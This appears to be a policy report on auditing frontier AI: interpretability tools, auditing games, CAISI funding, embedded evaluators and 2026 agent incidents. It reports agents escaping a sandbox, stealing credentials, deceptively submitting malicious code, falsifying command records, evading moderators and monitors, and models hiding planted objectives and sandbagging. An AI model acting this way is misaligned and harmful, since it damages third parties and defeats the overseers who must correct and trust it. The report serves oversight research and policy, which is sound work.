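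Without the corrections, substitutes do much worse. Barez and colleagues report that a fully replaced model gives the same top prediction as the original on only about half of prompts. A human-readable circuit may also cover little of the behaviour it is meant to explain. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an older result on circuits for matching verbs to subjects in Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters. About 100 features explained most of the behaviour, but the smaller circuits that researchers interpreted had a faithfulness of 0.21, where 1 means the circuit alone fully reproduces the behaviour.

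The substitute model's size adds to the difficulty. ByteDance's substitute needs a separate matrix from each of the original model's 36 layers to itself and to every later layer, 666 in all. By the paper's formulas, that comes to about 94 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as in the model it imitates. The number of matrices grows roughly with the square of the number of layers. Zhuo and colleagues found that the unexplained share falls predictably as the dictionary grows, so more computing would remove some of it, but even a perfect trace would explain only one answer to one prompt.

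### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer. An auditor can read these steps without special tools and can use a second model to search millions of them. This requires the full text, which anyone running an open-weight model can see but the developer of a closed model can withhold.

A model's written reasoning helps an auditor most when it reveals the fault. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tested an AI auditor on medical models that had been given hidden biases about patients' race, gender or age. The auditor found racial bias most often and age bias least often. Without access to a model's internals, its success correlated strongly (0.79) with how often the model openly used the bias in its written reasoning.

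Reasoning that shows nothing wrong is much weaker evidence, because a model's account of its thinking may not match what it did. Dehaene and colleagues cite earlier work on addition, in which a model's description of its method had little to do with how it got the result. The record of a model's reasoning will also become less useful if more models can keep their reasoning from alerting a monitor, as GPT-6 Astra could in OpenAI's tests.

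Circuit tracing might help check whether a model's written reasoning matches its internal computation. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces circuits for selected sentences of the reasoning to find mismatches. This check can miss mismatches that involve computation the trace doesn't capture.

### Auditing games

To test whether any of these tools helps in an investigation, researchers plant a secret in a model and ask people who don't know the secret to find it. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the best-known version in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025). They trained a model to believe that the graders used in its training had certain biases, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. The model learned to satisfy these biases, and further training taught it to hide that objective.

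Four teams then investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three found the objective. Goyal and colleagues add that teams succeeded with access to the weights and training data, while the team limited to an API failed. This is good evidence that deeper access helps, but it doesn't show which kind of access mattered. A team with the training data might find documents about chocolate and biased graders without ever examining an activation.

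Gurnee and colleagues later tried the Jacobian lens on the same model. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 readings even when the prompt was a simple multiplication, and never appeared in a comparison model without the planted objective. However, the researchers knew which words to look for. Most words on the list were ordinary ones like "assistant" and "chat", so an auditor who didn't know the objective could have overlooked "reward" and "bias".

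A single planted objective can't show how often a tool works. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B with 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's interests. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could submit ten guesses per attempt, and an attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

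| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |
| Putting the first words of many answers into the model's mouth | 51.6% |
| Having the model write many users' messages | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue many plain texts | 58.0% |

The three best tools need only unusual control over the input and a second model that generates many varied prompts, not access to the activations. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had weaker training against confessing. When the researchers used a stronger method to train models against confessing, white-box tools made the investigator slightly worse. The hardest models to audit had this stronger training and had learned their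 behaviour from example conversations. The average success rate on them was 22.2% across all tools.

White-box tools often found a relevant clue that the investigator then failed to use. For example, some of the models cheated on programming tasks by writing code that only satisfied the tests. A sparse autoencoder surfaced features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about coding and puzzles. In a more successful case, the same tool pointed to government regulation and helped the investigator detect a bias against AI laws in eight of 16 runs, up from one. The best black-box tools still did better, detecting it in 15. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise concludes that human auditors can use internal tools successfully, while AI investigators struggle to turn the signals into a hypothesis.

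The investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable model might make better use of the clues. But planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find, because narrow training changes a small and recognisable part of the network. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool's benefit in these games extends to behaviour that arises naturally. The success rates are therefore better for comparing tools than for predicting how often an audit of a frontier model would succeed.

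Black-box tools also have limits. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a game by Taylor and colleagues in which black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that underperformed on purpose. So an auditor who suspects a model of hiding an ability still has reason to look inside it, even though prompting works better for uncovering many other secrets.

### Can anyone explain a large network?

Some researchers expect these gaps to close as the tools improve. Others think a large network may have no explanation short enough for a person to follow. Dean Ball argues for the second view in *On AI "Black Boxes"*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional.

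Ball begins with the fact that nobody designs a network's inner workings. Training searches a vast space of possibilities and keeps what works, as evolution does, whether or not a person could understand the result. He then uses the physicist Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, which is that the only way to learn what some systems will do is to run every step, even if their rules are simple and fully known. If a network is such a system, an auditor could have every weight and activation and still find no shorter account of its behaviour. Wolfram also suspects that forcing networks to be understandable would take away much of their power.

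Ball also cites Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher at Anthropic, who says most of a network's features may be too rare for researchers to find and compares them to dark matter. Ball objects to rules that require perfect explainability, but he applauds interpretability research and expects models to become fairly predictable. He also co-wrote the auditing proposal by Brundage and colleagues.

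The best reply is that an audit doesn't need a complete explanation. Nobody can follow every molecule in a tank of gas, but an engineer can still predict whether the tank will burst. Similarly, an auditor may only need to know whether a model is pursuing a hidden objective, and that question can have a short answer even if the whole network has no short description. The Jacobian lens gives some support to this reply. Nobody designed the patterns it reads, yet one matrix per layer was enough to find them and to change what the model reported. No one has shown that the parts of a network that matter for safety are irreducible. Researchers already pursue both complete and partial explanations. Barez and colleagues distinguish an "ambitious" approach, which seeks a complete account of the mechanism, from a "pragmatic" one, which tries to solve particular safety problems.

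This reply holds better for finding a fault than for ruling one out. A partial explanation of a model can reveal a hidden objective. To show that the model has none, an auditor would have to know that the unexplained part contains nothing important. But that part is where rare features would be, including backdoors, which are designed to stay inactive until a trigger appears. Future tools may explain much more of a model, but current evidence can't show whether they will ever explain enough to certify that it is safe.

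### What governments have done with white-box access

The methods described here come mainly from companies and universities. CAISI had GLM-5.2's weights on its own servers, but its published assessment was based on the model's outputs. China's filing tests also assess outputs. The ByteDance study shows that advanced tracing work is under way in China, but it came from a company and two universities, not a state laboratory.

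Both governments could build on published work. ByteDance has released its substitute for Qwen3-8B, Anthropic has released code for the Jacobian lens, and Sheshadri and colleagues have released their models and investigator. Government staff could practise on models whose secrets are known and then examine the leading Chinese models, most of which have public weights.

CAISI would need the developer's agreement to look inside a closed American model. Given the lie-detection results, it could start by asking the developer to run a few thousand labelled transcripts and return the activations from one layer near the output. For a model the size of Llama 70B, one averaged set of activations for each of 3,000 replies would be about 50 megabytes, and the weights would never leave the company. But the auditor would have to trust that the activations were genuine. Goyal and colleagues note that activations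 from many layers are harder to fake than a single answer, so an auditor who doubts the developer's honesty should ask for more layers than lie detection requires.

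## Staff, time and money

A probe trained on a few thousand transcripts needs little computing, but skilled people have to label the transcripts, check the results and defend them to the developer. In the United States this work falls to CAISI. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, put the centre's funding for fiscal year 2026 at about $15 million, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal technology fund.

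The loan covered only fiscal 2025 and 2026, and fiscal 2027 began on 1 October. In November, the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) put the allocation at $10 million a year. Unless other money has replaced the loan, CAISI now has a third less funding than IFP counted.

CAISI may get more money. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) presents a request to raise its funding from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027. But the House's draft budget would cut NIST's laboratory funding, which CAISI depends on, from $844 million to $725 million. A separate House bill would write CAISI into law and authorize $20 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million. If the bill passes, Congress would still have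 to appropriate the $20 million.

The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The funding ratios differ because the Associated Press leaves out the loan and Transformer includes it, but both imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

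CAISI's headcount is harder to determine than its budget. IFP assumes a salary of $195,200 for each technical specialist, near the top of the ordinary federal scale, or about $350,000 with all other employment costs. It adds 10% for overhead, then a further 10% of the new total for outside contracts and 8% for computing. At those rates, $15 million would pay for about 33 people and $10 million for about 22. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the House science committee that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. He hopes to bring them in for "tours of duty". CAISI has still attracted some well-known researchers, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI.

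CAISI's leadership has been unstable. In April 2026 the White House removed a new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor resigned within months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports a plan to move three senior officials out of the centre to work under Kratsios and the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Having these officials closer to the president could bring CAISI more money and influence, but three people would be a large loss for an office that may employ a few dozen.

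Developers' documents reflect the difference between the two institutes. Transformer found that the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute discovered and none from CAISI. CAISI may have reported some privately, particularly from classified tests, so the cards are evidence of what it contributes publicly but only weak evidence of what it finds.

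### China's testing bodies

No comparable budget or headcount is known for China. The CAC, its local offices and CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute, each do part of the testing, and none has a known separate budget or staff count for frontier models. The staff they would need can be roughly estimated from the workload. The CAC completed 449 filings between March and October 2026, or about 56 a month. If each filing took one official a month to review, the work would occupy 56 people. If each took three people six weeks, a modest version of the lowest-level audit, it would occupy about 250. The CAC may have that many people, but no published figure confirms it.

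China's testing bodies also have ties to the firms they test. Several of those firms helped draft the filing standard, and CAICT belongs to a ministry that is also responsible for developing the industry. These ties bring in expertise that a regulator would struggle to hire, but they also give the firms influence over the tests. American developers would have similar influence if they helped CAISI define its benchmarks.

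### Six days at OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an unusually detailed account of what a small outside team can do at a leading developer. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues call this the only external investigation of the breach. They add that California's SB 53 did not even oblige OpenAI to report the incident, because the law defines critical safety incidents narrowly. The investigators were there because OpenAI had agreed to let them in, on these terms:

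| | What OpenAI allowed | What the investigators could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Seven, one of which OpenAI added | Examine how training produced the behaviour, whether it fitted a wider pattern, or whether the safeguards worked |
| Time | Two days at first, then two further visits | Stay until they had checked everything |
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol, for analysing the records | Query the internal model that made up about 95% of the agents involved |
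| Records | More than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts | Search OpenAI's systems themselves |
| Publication | A public report, including the scope and terms of the work | Publish other non-public information that OpenAI chose to redact |

If the team had stopped after the two planned days, it would have relied on OpenAI's own selection of transcripts. At first it had about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out the limits of this set, and for the last of the extra visits OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for the message board the agents had used. To check whether the new set was complete, the team drew 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in the set accounted for well over 95% of the activity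 on the board.

The ban on querying the main model was a more serious limit. With access to it, the investigators could have rerun the situation with different instructions and measured how often the agents still joined the attack. The transcripts show only what happened once. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and its own researchers could not use it either. That is a sensible precaution with a model that had just taken part in a break-in, but it means nobody can test the most obvious explanations.

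METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. At IFP's rates, three specialists cost about $27,000 for six days, so computing cost about 15 times as much as the time on site, though the team also worked on the report between visits. IFP's budget for CAISI sets computing at only 8% of the cost of staff and overhead. That may have been reasonable for an agency that runs benchmarks, but it looks much too low for one that has to examine thousands of long agent transcripts.

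### The budget for each model

How much CAISI can spend on each model depends on how many it has to examine. In Epoch AI's 2026 table of leading models, the lead changed hands 17 times in 28 months, so an agency that audited only new leaders would examine about seven models a year. It would miss strong models that never took first place, many of which come from the five firms with announced CAISI agreements. If each of those firms released four models a year that deserved an audit, CAISI would have 20 to examine. The true number depends on whether smaller and faster versions count.

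The table divides four possible budgets by these two numbers. The staff and computing columns use IFP's ratios.

| Annual budget | Staff | Computing | Per model, at 7 a year | Per model, at 20 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million (appropriation) | 22 | $0.7 million | $1.4 million | $0.5 million |
| $15 million (with the loan) | 33 | $1.0 million | $2.1 million | $0.75 million |
| $28 million (request for 2027) | 62 | $1.9 million | $4.0 million | $1.4 million |
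| $84 million (IFP's estimate of full need) | 185 | $5.7 million | $12 million | $4.2 million |

Even $10 million would pay for lowest-level audits of most or all of the 20 models, at Brundage and colleagues' price of $300,000 to $600,000 each, if CAISI spent it on nothing else. But CAISI also has to design tests, write standards, follow Chinese models and advise other agencies. In IFP's breakdown, running evaluations and monitoring the field take about a quarter of the money for the centre's four main areas of work. A quarter of $15 million is less than $200,000 for each of the 20 models.

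Re-running part of the training is harder to afford. Repeating 1% of a hypothetical frontier run would cost about $7 million, nearly half of the $15 million budget and more than the computing budget of an $84 million agency. CAISI could easily afford the same check on a run the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training, if it could get the checkpoints and data.

CAISI is as short of time as it is of money. At twenty models a year, a new one arrives every 18 days. If an audit takes six weeks, CAISI would need two or three full teams working at once, with no spare time for a difficult case or an incident. A staff of 22 could perhaps manage that if it did little else.

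### A larger public body

These sums are small for a national government. IFP compares its $84 million to the price of one F-35 fighter jet, and calculates that the United States would spend $850 million if it devoted the same share of its budget to AI testing as Britain. It also describes a $26 million version of CAISI, which could run basic evaluations of new models but would have little capacity to work with industry or foreign partners. The 2027 request is close to that version. IFP notes that officials prepared the request before Anthropic released Mythos Preview.

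The administration could find some of the money without waiting for Congress. IFP suggests moving funds within NIST, whose leaders have considerable discretion over about 70% of its main research account, or using a Commerce Department fund for one-off expenses. It also supports a bill to create a NIST foundation that could accept money from philanthropies and industry. This may work well for fellowships, but if the foundation paid for evaluations, firms could end up funding their own examiner, which is one of the problems a public body is supposed to avoid.

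Some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI out of the Commerce Department instead, according to Transformer. The department exists to promote growth, which can conflict with a finding that delays a product. The Department of Energy has national security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so a move there might also ease the computing shortage. Moving CAISI would not give it a right to see anything the companies hold. CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's model shortly before the government took the model offline in 2026, but its results seem to have had little influence on the decision, which senior officials and business leaders fought over.

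*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein and colleagues, 2024) draws on nine auditing regimes in other industries to work out what governments should do themselves. It recommends that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical audits that look inside a model, because the risks are high, the information is sensitive and developers' claims are expensive to verify. Private auditors under public supervision could handle black-box tests and reviews of governance and security more efficiently. The paper estimates that a jurisdiction as large as the United States might need hundreds of public employees for this, as in nuclear safety and the life sciences. An $84 million CAISI would employ about 185 people by IFP's ratios, at the low end of that range.

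Dividing the work this way makes sense for the United States because of secrecy, but the current arrangement is nearly the opposite. The public body mostly tests outputs, while private non-profits read the internal records.

### Licensed private auditors

The Great American AI Act, a draft bill by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have CAISI license and supervise private organisations that audit models. Frontier developers would have to hire a licensed auditor, but they wouldn't have to follow its recommendations. The draft would authorise $100 million for CAISI. Its sponsors had not introduced it by July 2026, and it had lost the support of most Democrats because of a clause that would override state laws.

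Licensing moves much of the expense to the developers. At AAL-1 prices, auditing 20 models would cost a total of $6 million to $12 million a year, which is trivial for these firms. Licensing also lets auditors pay salaries that a federal agency can't. The public body would still need staff who can recognise a bad audit. It would need fewer people than if it did every audit itself, but they would have to be just as skilled.

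The usual objection is that a firm that chooses and pays its auditor will prefer a lenient one. A licensing body can reduce this problem by assigning auditors or withdrawing licences for poor work. But it would need qualified people to recognise poor work, and as Khan points out, hardly any qualified auditors exist yet. In the first years, CAISI would therefore want to hire the same people it was licensing.

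### Evaluators inside the firms

Embedded evaluators work at the developer for long periods, with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has gone furthest with this, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. The METR employees cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

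METR could not re-run a segment of training without the architecture, but it can still study how models behave inside the company, which no benchmark can show. Anthropic plans three tiers of access, and METR has the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest, where evaluators study narrow questions and need approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. METR published its reviews of two other parts of that report on 20 October and 5 November. OpenAI made agreements with four organisations in November.

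In the Hugging Face investigation, METR spent its first two visits finding out which records it lacked. Embedding evaluators partly solves this problem, because people who stay for months learn where the records are and whom to ask. But they also get to know their hosts, and may hesitate to write something that would end the arrangement. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, says evaluators know they give something up for their privileged access, even if nobody says so.

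There is some evidence of this pressure. METR's investigators wrote that while drafting and editing their August report, they were conscious that they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their judgment calls. They stand by their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this influence, since a reader could not have detected it from the text. A government inspector with a legal right of entry would have much less reason to worry about being invited back.

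Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with deep access and many outside auditors with more independence but less access. Their experiments suggest that a government can use both, depending on the question. Outside auditors can check through an API whether a system treats two groups unequally, but lie detection requires someone inside the firm or data from inside it.

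The supply of embedded evaluators is also limited. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that one measure under discussion would bar staff embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but evaluators could not cover for colleagues at other firms. If each of the five firms with CAISI agreements needed a team of six, the teams would require 30 people, about as many as CAISI could employ on $15 million.

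### Internal audit

The Accord also requires an internal team to check that a firm's controls work. Internal auditors can see everything from the first day and don't create a risk of leaks. They are also the only auditors who could examine a model throughout its training without negotiating terms. They may report faults that embarrass the engineers, provided they answer to the board.

Internal auditors can't reassure a government that distrusts the firm's board. A state can still use internal audits without relying on them, for example by requiring the firm to keep the auditors' working papers and checking a sample. An inspector can judge the internal team's work by reading how it investigated five problems, which takes far less work than investigating five problems from scratch. This suits a small agency, but CAISI's announced agreements don't provide for it.

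Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn asks what role government testing has if the largest firms both evaluate their systems internally and hire outside evaluators. One answer is that only the government can combine evidence from competing firms. An evaluator tied to one developer can't tell whether a fault is unique to that developer or common to all.

### Who may publish the findings

Developers and evaluators publicly agree that auditors should report freely. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September 2026 that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed their "editorial independence" days later. But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both firms were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish.

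Both firms dispute at least part of this account. Anthropic said the account did not describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to approve reports until they had established a working relationship. OpenAI said it did not seek to approve full reports but did redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Existing contracts may be stricter. One that Reuters saw could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

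The same fact can be both a trade secret and a safety finding. In METR's August report, OpenAI removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model behind the attack. Those details may well be valuable to a competitor, but they would also help a reader judge whether other models trained the same way might behave as badly. OpenAI also limited the report to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. The private version contained more than 100, so METR paraphrased some of the rest.

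By mid-October Anthropic had accepted terms that address much of this. It can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing the hidden information. That warns readers, but they still can't judge who is right. Giving a government body a confidential, unredacted copy, much as Khan proposed for developers' compliance reports, would let someone outside the dispute decide.

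More than 200 researchers, including the Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a letter calling for evaluators to control their findings, have broad access and be protected from retaliation. CAISI's evaluators do not yet have any of these. On 26 June, Senator Budd's office (2026) wrote to two White House officials to ask about the reported order to stop publishing test findings, but the centre was still not publishing research in November. A non-profit working under an agreement with Anthropic now has clearer rights to inform the public than the government's evaluators do.

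### Audits run by AI

METR's investigators could not have read all 1,300 transcripts in their evidence themselves. Most were very long, often many millions of tokens. Even at an average of two million, one person reading 300 tokens a minute would need about 70 working years. The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol agents search the transcripts and pick out passages for people to check. These agents often directed other agents. METR says the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without this help.

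The agents also made mistakes that took a while to notice. One left out a large amount of data while preparing a chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A third wrote a summary that did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description. When the investigators had another agent review the case, it suggested that the summary might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the action. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

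The investigators do not give an overall error rate, but an auditor needs one because searches can miss cases. When the investigators used Sol to look for transcripts in which agents had falsified the record of their own commands, it found 96 but missed others they already knew about. An auditor can estimate the number of missed cases by running a second search with a different model. If the second search finds 80 falsified transcripts, and 60 of them are among the first 96, then the first search caught 75% of those 80, which suggests a true total of about 96 / 0.75 = 128. The estimate will be too low if both models tend to miss the same cases, such as a subtle kind of falsification.

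Controlled tests also show that automated auditors are useful but miss a lot. In AuditBench, an AI investigator with the best tools missed the planted behaviour in 42% of attempts, so finding nothing is only weak evidence that a model is safe. Automated monitors inside companies have similar weaknesses. METR reported in October that one of its employees and one of Redwood's spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.

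METR was also concerned that the analyst, GPT-5.6 Sol, might not be neutral. It was one of the two models that took part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. They noticed no case in which it lied, but were not confident that they would have caught it. OpenAI also supplied the credits and set the limits on how fast the team could use the model, which it raised tenfold over the three visits. Its cyber filters blocked some of the analysis until OpenAI switched them off. OpenAI was evidently helpful, and none of this suggests bad faith, but a less cooperative firm could slow an audit by not raising the limits.

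Using a rival's closed model would avoid the conflict of interest in using the developer's own, but the auditor would have to send the developer's secrets to the rival. An open-weight model running on machines at the developer's offices avoids both problems. It would probably analyze the records less well than the developer's best model, and the auditor would have to pay for the machines. An American auditor could use one of NVIDIA's Nemotron models. If a Chinese agency had one firm's records, it could examine them on the agency's computers with another firm's model, because most leading developers in China publish their weights.

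## Keeping the findings current after release

An audit report describes a system as it was during the audit, and the developer can change that system the next day. If an auditor had finished testing GPT-4o on 24 April 2025, the findings would have been out of date by the 25th, when OpenAI released an update that flattered users but kept the same name. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Even their lowest-level audit can take longer than that, so some findings could be out of date before the auditor publishes them.

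### What makes a finding expire

New weights are the most obvious reason an audit's findings go out of date, but a model can also behave differently when its weights stay the same. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks the computers around it during a hacking exercise. In its technical report on the breach, OpenAI writes that this rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software. An auditor who tested only the product could therefore badly underestimate what the same model does on a researcher's test system without them. A firm could also invalidate the result by rewriting the instructions.

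Connections to other systems matter too, and the firm may not know what they allow. OpenAI ran the agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access, but let them fetch software packages from an internal server. The agents found flaws in that server's software and used it to reach the internet. An auditor who copied "no internet access" from the design documents would have been wrong.

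Some models also do damage before anyone outside the company has a reason to examine them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that the company gave to some employees. The model failed in ways that the pre-deployment tests had not covered, so OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited use. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so an audit triggered by release would never have covered it.

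### Findings with conditions attached

Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding state the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when an important one fails. For example, an auditor might report that a skilled team found no way to get a working attack out of a model, provided that the weights, filters and tools stay the same. If the firm then gave the model a new tool, the finding would lapse until someone rechecked it.

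One proposal combines three kinds of review. Auditors would closely examine what changes slowly, such as governance and safety culture, at set intervals. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review. Software would continuously monitor whatever changes fastest, such as the API's behaviour and the firm's settings.

For this to work, the firm has to keep telling the auditor what has changed. One way to divide up that information would be:

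| Condition of the finding | What the firm would have to share |
|---|---|
| The weights are the same | A hash of every version in use, and notice of each new one |
| The safeguards are the same | Versions and settings of the filters, and the standing instructions |
| The tools are the same | A list of what each deployment can reach, with results of attempts to get past the limits |
| Use inside the firm is the same | A register of internal deployments, including unreleased models |
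| Nothing has contradicted the finding | Monitoring alerts, including those that staff dismissed |

Disclosing the items in the first two rows would pose little risk to a firm. A hash reveals nothing about the weights, and an auditor can keep the standing instructions confidential. The last two are much more sensitive because they expose research plans and embarrassing mistakes. METR's employee-level access at Anthropic probably comes closest to providing them.

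An auditor can do some of the monitoring without the firm's help. Sending 1,000 test prompts a day through an API would cost only a few dollars. If the model's refusal rate on harmful requests dropped from 95% to 90%, daily refusals would fall from about 950 to 900, far more than chance would normally explain. Changes in the rate of rare faults would take longer to detect. If serious failures rose from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, the auditor would see about one a day instead of one every ten days, and would need a week or two to be confident of the change. This testing would not cover models that the firm uses only internally.

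### How long it took to notice

Continuous monitoring can only cover what the firm has noticed. The incidents of 2026 are a useful test of this limit because they involved some of the world's richest AI developers.

OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face was the first to notice. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company uses language models to sort security alerts and that a combination of signals exposed the intrusion. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, and announced the breach on 16 July without knowing whose agents they were.

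OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alert drew OpenAI's attention to agents attacking its internal systems. This attack was separate from the events that led to Hugging Face. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. By 20 July OpenAI had concluded that its own agents were probably responsible, and it said so publicly on 21 July.

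The Medicare case took much longer. OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending, and the agent broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The break-in happened early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after looking back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The team emailed the responsible agency on 10 September. The agent had read program files and settings, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) reported the breach on 24 September, when it became public.

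Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, according to Anadolu Agency, that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April.

| Incident | Began | Who detected it | Developer knew by | Public | Days until developer knew | Days until public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 20 July | 16 July (Hugging Face); 21 July (OpenAI) | 9 | 5; 10 |
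| OpenAI agent and the Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI, in a later review | 12 August | 24 September | At most 54 | 97 |
| Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations | April | Disclosed by Anthropic | 30 July at the latest | 30 July | At most 120 | 91–120 |

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts 84 days from the Medicare break-in to the email, but it uses the American date for the break-in and the Australian date for the email. Using Australian dates for both gives 83 days.

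Outsiders also exposed a fourth case. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes about 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Fortune (2026) reports that the wiki's moderators began deleting pages in June and that one agent responded by posting a workaround on a backup page. The activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI. The researchers who investigated took this as a sign that employees had found out. The public learned of the episode only when those researchers published their report on 4 September. OpenAI acknowledged a day later that it had not disclosed it.

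These delays may not be typical, because the table can't include undiscovered incidents, some of which may have gone unnoticed for longer than any it lists. MeriTalk describes a less serious case in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department between May and August. The case became public in the autumn, when The New York Times reported it.

### Would better engineering have been enough?

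A defender of the firms could reply that these were containment and logging faults, which ordinary engineering can correct. Blocking a network connection or making an alarm reach the right person doesn't require a theory of how neural networks think.

OpenAI's report gives this reply a good deal of support. The company now requires high-risk code to run inside virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls. A second system reads the agents' written reasoning and actions and is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. If staff can't confirm a false alarm within another 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

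That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved its searches after learning what to look for. It also concerns alarms, and several had already gone off. On 26 May an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network, and the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the package server. The responders took the server offline, rebuilt it and blocked the routes they knew about. Less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw.

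Often in those weeks, nobody both understood what the alarm meant and had the authority to stop the work. OpenAI admits that the agents' messaging was not apparent to the leaders responsible for responding to incidents. Better procedures can fix this, but an outside auditor would want to see them work. The auditor could stage a harmless breakout without warning the on-call staff and time how long they take to stop it.

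The logs may also be vulnerable. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's systems, including credentials for sensors in its security monitoring tool. An agent that can interfere with the sensors could undermine any audit that depends on them. The solution, a second monitoring system that shares no passwords with the first, is again fairly ordinary engineering.

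In the Medicare case, faster detection would have removed at most 54 of the 83 days before OpenAI emailed the agency. The other 29 came after the company had documented the break-in. OpenAI attributed that gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the credentials. The difference suggests that a reporting deadline would have helped Australia more than additional monitoring.

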